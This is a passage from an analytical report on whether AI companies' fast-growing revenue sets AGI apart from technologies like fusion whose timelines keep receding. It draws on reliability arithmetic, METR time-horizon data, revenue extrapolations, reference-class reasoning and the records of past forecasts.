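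Some of Anthropic's partners need loans to build their data centres. If lenders became nervous, the capacity could arrive late or cost more, and Anthropic might then be unable to serve its customers even if demand was still growing.

Competition could weaken the loop by pushing prices down. OpenAI has cut its prices, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot offer cheaper models that customers can modify and run themselves. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use added about $6 billion, ten times the amount lost to lower prices. Transistor makers also gained far more from new sales than they lost from falling prices. However, AI prices could fall so close to the cost of serving customers that no company would have enough left to pay for research.

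Investors could lose a lot of money without the loop breaking. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that Anthropic's opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes", given the unknowns about competition and the size of the market. If Anthropic's sales stopped growing at $81 billion, many people who had bought its shares would probably lose money, but the company could still fund a large research programme if it could renegotiate its commitments. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not adopted them yet.

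If investment had suddenly stopped, OpenAI would have had to cut its costs by more than 60 percent to cover them from sales, based on its 2025 figures. Anthropic would have had to cut its third-quarter costs by about 3 percent, but it would still have needed lenders to keep financing its suppliers' data centres.

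## Is general AI itself a threshold that today's revenue may not reach?

AI companies sell products that improve in small steps, but general AI could still be a threshold. Customers will pay for a model that does half of a programmer's work, but general AI has to do the full range of human cognitive work. Some forecasters use narrower goals, such as fully automating AI research or every job that people can do from home. Sales of today's products might grow for years without leading to any of these, just as neutron sales may never lead to fusion electricity.

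### What models can already do

AI can already solve extremely hard problems, at least where someone can check the answer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI thought it likely that AI would solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a $1 million reward, in 88 hours. Patel reports that AI has also produced hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades. Models have made more progress on work with checkable answers, such as finding counterexamples, than on developing new theories.

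Models can also do long jobs. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives people and models the same tasks and records how long the people take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing. In METR's original data, the best models' horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the original tasks, so it added much longer ones for an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

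The update also included tasks that need more judgement, and models did much worse on these. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, but calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel thinks models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

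### Why small error rates matter in long jobs

Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake in any step spoils the result, and nobody catches mistakes along the way. If each step goes right 99 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step job | On a 100-step job | On a 1,000-step job |
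|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led the AI team behind Tesla's driver assistance, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. A system that works 90 percent of the time can look impressive in a demonstration, but it has reached only the first nine.

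Even so, steady work on reliability would let models do much longer jobs. Each extra nine of reliability lets a model take on jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. If time horizons double every four months, a tenfold increase takes about 13 months. But some tenfold increases may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

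Employers usually want much better than an even chance of success. Suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong in any minute of a task, and its 50 percent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is 16 hours. Its 80 percent horizon is then about 5 hours, and its 99 percent horizon is only 14 minutes.

Ordinary work also seems to be harder for models than benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and definite criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with figures from OpenAI and Google on how it performs inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A model estimated from benchmarks to manage 33-hour tasks would manage tasks of about one hour at OpenAI.

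The reliability a model needs before anyone will buy it depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a 100-step report is worth $100 if it is right and costs the buyer $200 if it is wrong. At 99 percent reliability per step, the buyer loses an average of $90 on each report, even if the AI is free. At 99.9 percent, the buyer gains an average of $71. The break-even point is about 99.6 percent, so improving a model from 90 to 99 percent would bring in no money from this customer.

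Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Improving the strong steps helps little while a weak one remains. If a model did 99 steps of a 100-step job perfectly but got the last one right only half the time, the job would fail half the time.

### How unreliable models earn money

Checking for errors during a job makes an unreliable model much more useful. Suppose an automatic test finds every mistake at the end of the 100-step job, and the model starts again whenever it fails. At 99 percent reliability per step, the model needs an average of 273 steps to produce one good result. If the test runs after every ten steps, the model repeats only the ten steps that failed, and the average falls to about 111. Programmers can often test code this way, which helps explain why coding agents sold so well. But a model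 that has misunderstood the job may repeat the same mistake every time, so retries will help less in practice than in this example.

People can check the work too. Suppose a reviewer charges $20 per report and catches every bad one, which the buyer then throws away. At 99 percent reliability per step, the buyer gains about $17 per report instead of losing $90. The break-even point falls from 99.6 to 98.4 percent reliability per step, and every improvement beyond that benefits the buyer. Once more than 90 percent of the reports are right, the buyer does better without the reviewer.

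Review is less helpful when checking the work takes as long as doing it. An engineer can run a program to see if it works, but someone reviewing a business plan may have to repeat most of the analysis to find its flaws. Reviewers can also stop paying attention, as Google's employees did in its self-driving test cars. Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about whether engineers would still review most code in 2030. One thought they would, because companies would be nervous about code that nobody understood. The other thought engineers would find it dispiriting to look for mistakes in code better than their own and would start approving everything.

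Still, human review suits office work better than driving. The driver of a partly automated car has to watch the road for the whole trip, but an engineer can check a coding agent's work after it finishes. If the agent can work alone for a day instead of an hour, the engineer has more time for other work, and an employer will pay for that.

### Do products pull research away from AGI?

Pursuing revenue could slow progress towards AGI if customers want other products. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post, argued this in response to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The post predicted that investors would eventually tire of losses and demand profits. Companies would then move staff and computing power to products such as customer-service chatbots, because building a superhuman AI researcher "only pays off via ultimate AGI". Sales might eventually pay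 for AGI, but much more slowly than investors could.

The post pointed out that OpenAI was worth about four times as much as Anthropic, although Claude seemed to be the best model for coding. It concluded that investors cared more about OpenAI's famous consumer brand than about who would reach AGI first. Coding ability then turned out to be extremely profitable. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by November 2026, investors valued the two companies about equally and Anthropic had the higher run-rate revenue.

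Coding agents are also research tools, so selling them does not necessarily take effort away from general AI. Patel reports that the 10 percent of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day in early summer 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

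These are the companies' own figures, and they measure use rather than results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that the agents speed up research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team studied internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

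METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. But its estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

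A company with a larger budget may spend a smaller share of it on general research and still spend more money. Half of a $10 billion budget is $5 billion, while a tenth of a $100 billion budget is $10 billion. Sales also attract investment. Edelman's very rough rule is that investors will put about ten times a field's current revenue into it each year.

But companies may improve some abilities much faster than others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, works best when a computer can check the result. It is harder to use for teaching a model to choose research directions, because it may take months or years to find out whether a choice was good.

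### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and do not claim that this limit is permanent. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

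If agents remain weak at open-ended work, people will still have to do it, and their speed will limit how fast AI research can go. Suppose AI does part of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The research then goes twice as fast if AI does half of it, ten times as fast if AI does 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast if AI does 99 percent. Partial automation is valuable, but most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so fully automated research could behave much like a threshold.

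Patel expects that AI will not need much judgement to speed up its own development. Mathematicians want new ideas as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel thinks a model could find many of these methods by repeatedly trying combinations of known techniques. For example, other researchers identified attention, the transformer's main technique, before the 2017 paper that introduced the design. The researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

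METR's result somewhat supports Patel's argument. Anthropic's research appears to have sped up even though AI agents could not write an acceptable research paper by themselves. But METR measured progress mostly on well-defined tasks, where models are strongest, so its result doesn't show that AI could take over the rest of a researcher's job.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models Anthropic had by mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

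Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI's effects depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what models can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Revenue could therefore lag behind what models can do, which would make it a poor guide to how close AGI is.

### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind GATE, used revenue to forecast when AI would be able to do all remote work. Erdil estimated that people worldwide earned roughly $20 trillion a year in jobs they could do remotely, and took this as the revenue AI would bring in once it had automated those jobs. Erdil then extended the sales trend at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to see when its sales would reach that level.

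If Nvidia's sales kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach that level in 7 or 8 years. But since early 2023 their growth had been linear, with annualized sales rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil thought a path between these two was most likely, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. Erdil's median forecast was about 20 years, with around a 30 percent chance that it would take only 10.

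The forecast depends heavily on the rate of slowdown. The table uses a simplified version in which revenue starts at $100 billion a year and takes one year to double the first time. The last column shows how long revenue would take to reach $2 trillion, in case competition pushes the price of AI work down to a tenth of the wages it replaces.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion | Years to reach $2 trillion |
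|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 11 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 18 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 34 | 8.7 |
| 50% | About 200 | About 20 |

Erdil wrote that any slowdown would imply that automation was decades away, but in this version a 10 percent slowdown adds less than four years to the wait. The revenue target matters just as much. With a 30 percent slowdown, lowering the target to $2 trillion cuts the wait from 34 years to less than 9. A lower target may be reasonable, because cheap AI could automate a lot of work while earning far less than people were paid to do it.

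Since then, revenue has grown much faster than Erdil's slowdown would suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled their combined revenue in 2024. If their growth rate had then fallen by 30 percent with each doubling, the next four doublings would have taken about four and a half years. They took about 19 months, according to You and Bye's figures. This is only a rough test, because Erdil used Nvidia's sales, which cover more of the industry than these two companies' sales do.

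Revenue growth could also still slow. By Parekh's figures, the two companies together had run-rate revenue of about $150 billion in November 2026, less than 1 percent of $20 trillion. Erdil cites the internet industry as a warning. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Erdil also had a reason for long timelines that did not depend on revenue. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at long research tasks. Erdil therefore expected AI to need, at least at first, no less computing power than the brains of the workers it replaced. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres might buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

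By November 2026 Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The 2025 forecast for remote work implied about 2045, so if the two goals are similar, the date has moved about five years earlier. Erdil now gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent.

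They disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up AI research without more chips or data. Erdil thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of this within three years. In 2025, Erdil gave a similar event only about a 10 percent chance over a whole decade. Erdil's main reason for doubt then was that researchers would run short of real-world data and computing power for experiments, however many AI systems worked on the problem.

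### AI as a series of small thresholds

You and Bye suggest that AI revenue jumps when models pass a "critical threshold", as they did with ChatGPT and later with coding agents. Growth is fast while new customers adopt the product, then slows until models pass another threshold that opens a new market. Future thresholds might include the ability to carry out large projects and to automate office work outside programming.

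Selling AI is similar to Adner and Levinthal's model, in which each buyer has their own functional threshold. Suppose customers will only buy AI for a job if it succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. At 99 percent reliability per step, a company can sell AI for 10-step jobs. At 99.9 percent it can also sell AI for 100-step jobs, and at 99.99 percent for 1,000-step jobs. Each job has a sharp threshold, but the company has something to sell at every stage. Customers don't have to wait for AGI to buy AI, so although AGI is a threshold by definition, it may not be one for them.

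However, the steps might not be evenly spaced. Sevilla and Edelman expected a long tail of cognitive tasks to be especially hard to automate, perhaps including tracking a strategic situation or following a plan consistently over a long time. If all the remaining jobs need those abilities, companies could spend years on improvements that open no new markets. In 2025, their rough forecasts for AI that could do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person were 2034 and 2035.

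AI companies could probably survive a short gap of this kind while new customers adopted existing models. You and Bye estimate that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then. But they note that growth from new adoption usually slows after a few years. A two-year gap would therefore be much easier to survive than a ten-year gap.

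## Does earning revenue take AI out of the receding-timeline reference class?

Revenue is only a moderate reason to treat AI differently from fusion. Several technologies with plenty of customers arrived years late, and customers may pay for products that do little to bring AGI closer. AI's record against recent forecasts is better evidence, because models have passed many milestones sooner than independent forecasters expected. But those milestones fall short of AGI, which could still arrive late.

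The argument from revenue has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The predicted dates for fusion power and useful quantum computers moved later partly because neither field had much revenue.
2. AI has revenue.
3. AI's revenue speeds up progress towards the goal that people are forecasting.
4. Therefore, the record of fusion and quantum computing is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

These premises do not fully support the conclusion. Suppose a fusion project is 40 years late, and a lack of revenue caused 10 years of the delay. A project with plenty of revenue but the same technical problems would still be 30 years late. The argument works only if the other causes of delay are also weaker for AI.

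### Did missing revenue push the dates back?

Lack of revenue probably explains part of why fusion's timelines have receded, because budget cuts do more damage to a field that has no sales to fall back on. But ITER and Helion both missed target dates while they had money, so it can't be the whole explanation.

*Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests another cause in a footnote. Many fusion projects are large international collaborations, and they may miss their targets because of how governments organise them rather than because of the technology. A private company's schedule is a partial test of this. Commonwealth planned to finish SPARC in 2025, but in August 2026 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with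 $1B funding round*). The delay is modest by fusion's standards, but it happened without an international collaboration or an obvious shortage of money.

The premise is weaker for quantum computing, because its predicted dates have not clearly receded. The leading companies set targets for 2029 and could still meet them. The hardware also improved quickly, although hardly anyone bought it for practical use.

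### Does AI's revenue bring AGI closer?

AI companies earn revenue and buy computing power on a huge scale. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

However, AI revenue can grow faster than expected even when AI progress is slower than expected. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, or about 70 percent more than in the scenario. But two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at only about 65 percent of the scenario's pace across their quantitative measures. They later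 raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

One reason for the difference may be that skills learned in one kind of work do not always carry over to another. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, many researchers hoped in early 2025 that training models on mathematics and coding would also make them good at messier jobs. By the end of the year the models were much better at both, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Coding agents then improved, which 80,000 Hours attributes to training specifically on that kind of work. If every new job needs its own training, revenue from coding could pay for years of improvement in coding without producing an AI that can do most jobs.

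Patel argues that AI methods are more general than the skills of any one model. Google's researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at writing text and generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, then applied the same methods elsewhere. A company that funds research into better coding may therefore discover something that improves every later model.

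The premise is therefore fairly safe if the goal is an AI that can do long programming jobs, since customers already pay for that. It is much less certain for AGI, which may require abilities that customers aren't paying companies to develop today.

### The LessWrong debate

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* takes the opposite view, comparing the two technologies on three points.

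| | Fusion | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Physicists fully understand the laws that govern it | Researchers do not agree on how it would work, or whether it would |
| Design | Scientists agree that an existing blueprint will work | Most think existing designs will fail however much anyone scales them up |
| Money | A worldwide consortium is spending tens of billions of dollars | The largest projects cost tens of millions and often seem too expensive |

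From this, the poster concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion, and probably much further away.

The claim about money is now out of date. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, while private fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion in total. By the poster's reasoning, AI now has the advantage. But one commenter objected at the time that fusion's funding reflected the opinions of politicians and the public, so it was weak evidence about the technology. The same objection applies to the money AI companies raise from investors, but less to their sales, because customers can see whether a product works.

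Later progress also counts against the claim about designs, though it could still turn out to be right about AGI. Companies scaled up existing designs and combined them with new training methods, and the resulting models can solve famous mathematical problems and do long programming jobs. Commenters also disputed the claim about fusion. One said there was no consensus that a tokamak could produce practically usable energy. The poster replied that nearly everyone who had studied fusion thought a tokamak could reach a gain above 1. They could both be right, because a tokamak can have a gain slightly above 1 and still produce no electricity to sell.

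AI still has no theory comparable to the physics of fusion, but this has mattered less than the poster expected. Patel points out that deep learning, the approach behind modern AI, has needed little new theory over the past 15 years. Researchers can try a method and keep it if it works. Theory is still very useful for forecasting. As a commenter noted, physical laws show how hard fusion is and rule out many approaches. A fusion engineer can calculate how far a plasma is from ignition, but AI researchers have no similar way to measure how far they are from AGI.

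The poster also gave fusion less than an even chance of achieving "positive energy" by 2035. The National Ignition Facility did so in 2022 in the sense of releasing more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel, but no fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it uses.

### OpenAI and Commonwealth Fusion Systems

In late 2023, OpenAI and Commonwealth had similar numbers of employees. AI Impacts found that OpenAI had 770, while Commonwealth had more than 600, plus over 100 contractors. OpenAI had raised about five times as much money, but most of it came from one investment by Microsoft after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI was also two or three years older, and at Commonwealth's age it had raised less. AI Impacts cautiously concluded that investors did not value the two technologies wildly differently.

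Their finances have since diverged. Commonwealth raised $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in 2026, which World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes as the largest round in fusion since the company's $1.8 billion round in 2021. Commonwealth's announcement puts its total at $4 billion, nearly double what it had raised by the end of 2023. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $1.3 billion in October 2023. In 2025 it sold $13.1 billion of services and spent $34 billion, more than eight times as much as Commonwealth has raised in its history.

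This fits the idea that a commercial feedback loop changes how much a company can spend, but revenue did not get OpenAI to its first big success. OpenAI built ChatGPT mostly with other people's money and released it about seven years after its founding. Commonwealth had planned to complete SPARC in the same amount of time. The companies diverged after ChatGPT had customers.

AI Impacts expected Commonwealth to attract much more funding if SPARC reached a gain above 1. That may well happen, but the money would have to come from investors again, because SPARC cannot generate electricity to sell. OpenAI's breakthrough was also a product, so the company could earn revenue from it.

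The comparison covers only one pair of companies, and AI Impacts made it when ChatGPT was already a success. Matching ten AI companies with ten fusion companies in 2018 and following all twenty would have given better evidence. Many of the AI companies would probably have failed too.

### The reference class problem

Anyone who uses fusion's record to forecast AI has to decide that the two belong in the same class. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century.

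Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old customer who smokes and runs marathons is to die this year. In the insurer's records, 1 percent of smokers that age die each year, compared with 0.2 percent of marathon runners. Both figures are correct. Records of smokers who run marathons would be more relevant, but the insurer may have only a dozen of them.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. That works well for insurers, who have millions of customers. But AI is the only member of the class of technologies that do intellectual work and earn over $100 billion a year, so forecasters have to use broader classes that fit AI less well.

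| Class that might include AGI | What its record suggests |
|---|---|
| Technologies with a hard threshold, such as fusion | The date may keep moving later |
| Earlier predictions of human-level AI | Confident early dates are usually wrong |
| Technologies with sales on the way, such as driverless cars | Long delays are possible despite revenue |
| Computer chips | Steady improvement can continue for decades |
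| AI tests since 2024 | Milestones may come earlier than expected |

Someone who already believes that AGI is near can compare it to chips, while a sceptic can compare it to fusion. Forecasters sometimes call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers with another comparison. In the replies to the LessWrong post, for example, one commenter compared fusion with a giant railway that Hitler planned in the 1930s. The railway needed no dramatic new technology but never got built, whereas surprising inventions such as smartphones did arrive. Another commenter thought AGI might be more like a nuclear bomb than a reactor, because it would sustain itself once achieved. The same commenter then made the opposite case, pointing out that fusion happens naturally in stars while nobody has found intelligence anywhere but Earth.

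A forecaster's good record with one technology does not settle which class AI belongs to either. Ramez Naam predicted the fall in the price of solar power, an incremental technology, long before most people expected it. But Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical that AI will suddenly take off by improving itself.

A reference class is more useful when it is based on what caused the delays than on general resemblance. The argument from revenue does this by claiming that a lack of revenue caused some of fusion's delay. That claim needs testing on other technologies, and the small sample in this report gives it little support. Three of the four cases with substantial revenue fell far behind schedule, compared with two of the three without it.

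### How far should revenue change the odds?

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a forecaster's opinion. As an invented example, suppose that before looking at revenue, a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance (odds of 4 to 1) that AGI belongs to the receding class. The forecaster expects fast revenue growth in 10 percent of receding cases and 60 percent of other cases.

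Now imagine 100 technologies for which those odds are right. Eighty are receding cases, and 8 of them have fast-growing revenue. The other 20 are not, and 12 of them have it. Of the 20 technologies with fast-growing revenue, 8 are receding cases, so the chance that AGI is one of them falls from 80 to 40 percent. In terms of odds, the calculation is

4 × (0.10 / 0.60) = 0.67, or 2 to 3.

If 30 percent of receding cases have fast-growing revenue instead of 10 percent, then 24 of the 36 technologies with fast-growing revenue are receding cases. AGI would then have a 67 percent chance of belonging to the receding class, so it still probably belongs there.

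The table shows the result for different starting odds, always assuming fast revenue growth in 60 percent of the other cases.

| Starting odds that AGI is a receding case | If 10% of receding cases have fast revenue growth | If 30% do | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 to 1 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 9 to 1 | 60% | 82% | 90% |

In the last column, revenue is equally common in both groups, so it makes no difference. The argument therefore depends on how often technologies earn fast-growing revenue and still keep missing their dates.

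Nobody has properly counted how often technologies with receding timelines earn substantial revenue, but some do. Sales of Lisp machines more than doubled in 1986, and driver assistance earned billions of dollars while driverless cars were late. These cases favor 30 percent over 10. However, neither business grew as fast as AI at anything close to AI's present size. If the test is revenue that triples every year and covers most of a leading company's costs, few receding technologies would pass, so 10 percent may be closer. A middle value of 20 percent gives a 57 percent chance.

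The forecaster could also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the forecaster has reached a 67 percent chance that AI belongs in the receding class, and then learns that AI has also beaten most predictions, which is three times as likely outside that class. If this were independent of revenue, the chance would fall to 40 percent. But better models both raise revenue and beat predictions, so the evidence overlaps and the chance should be between 40 and 67 percent.

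### Have AI forecasts been too early or too late?

A more direct test of whether AI has a receding timeline is whether its milestones keep arriving later than forecast. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, in August 2025: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September 2026 |
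| Most forecasters: models would have an 80% chance of completing three-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | They reached this in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | They had $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | It solved one in September 2026 |

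Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen months.

Fusion companies promise earlier dates than independent experts do, and so far the experts' caution has looked justified. AI company leaders also have an incentive to promise early dates, but the independent forecasters were less accurate than they were. If AI research were repeatedly turning out harder than expected, the independent forecasters should have been too optimistic as well.

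Todd's result is limited because the 18 months were an unusually good period for AI, and most of the forecasts covered test scores or revenue rather than whether AI could replace a worker. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic growth, as most forecasters expected. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 for OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies may also prove too high.

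Other reviews found less bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an expert survey on 32 milestones six years after the experts answered it, and judged their overall view of progress "just right".

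Bold one-year predictions have a mixed record too. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Together, these reviews suggest that forecasts of AI milestones have been about right or too cautious, whereas a receding timeline would make them consistently too optimistic.

Predictions about whole jobs have been much less accurate. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Amodei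 later said this had come true inside Anthropic, but it had not for programmers worldwide.

Predicted dates for AGI have moved both later and earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the website Metaculus began 2025 expecting strong AGI in July 2031 and ended the year expecting it in November 2033, a slip of 28 months in one year. If that had continued, AGI would have been a clear example of a receding timeline. But forecasts had moved to much earlier dates in the years before 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to expect rapid, self-reinforcing progress.

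A timeline does not have to recede just because progress is slower than predicted. If AI advances at 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's dates slip by about four months every year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that the scenario's last phase, from automated coding to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. They expect it to take somewhat longer, because growth in computing power and staff will probably slow.

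### Why Patel changed sides

Dwarkesh Patel was a prominent sceptic about short timelines. 80,000 Hours quotes Patel's earlier complaint that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote that it would arrive by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

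Patel's main reasons were AI's progress in mathematics and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, not revenue. Patel expects companies to automate AI research within a couple of years, and thinks this would produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that current models can prove results but have shown little ability to ask powerful questions or discover new fields. Patel replies that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

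Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. In reply, Patel suggests measures such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also helped with a study of data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement in early-stage training than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it better and generate more of it artificially, which Patel thinks AI could also learn to do.

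This is a good answer for the early stage of training, where a computer can measure success exactly. It is a weaker answer to Wu on jobs such as video editing, which Patel says GPT-6 still can't do well enough, because a system that is fast at games might still edit video poorly. Patel's change of mind therefore adds a plausible route to AGI, but the route works only if improvements in measurable research lead to improvements in everything else.

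### What if growth slows around 2030?

AI's feedback loop could weaken even if customers keep spending. In March 2025, Todd argued that the main drivers of progress, such as larger training runs and longer thinking time, could continue until at least 2028 but would probably hit limits soon after. In October 2026, Todd reported that all of them were still working.

The limits are physical as well as financial. Todd estimated that AI chips would use at least 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would need 40 percent or more. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC could make about five times as many AI chips by switching production from phone chips, but making 50 times as many would be extremely difficult. Companies would also run short of researchers to hire, and new discoveries would become harder to make.

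80,000 Hours gives the same period, 2028 to 2032. Until then, AI companies can grow by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other industries. After that, they will have to wait for the world to produce more. The next big model might also cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors would hesitate to pay that unless AI was already replacing workers on a massive scale.

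A shortage of chips or power would act like the revenue cap in the growth model, because extra money would mainly raise their price. Suppose researchers need a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which counts both computing power and better methods. That would take 2.8 years if effective compute grew 12-fold a year, 6.3 years if it grew threefold, and 17 years if it grew 1.5-fold. A forecaster who assumed 12-fold growth would miss the date by more than a decade if growth fell to 1.5-fold.

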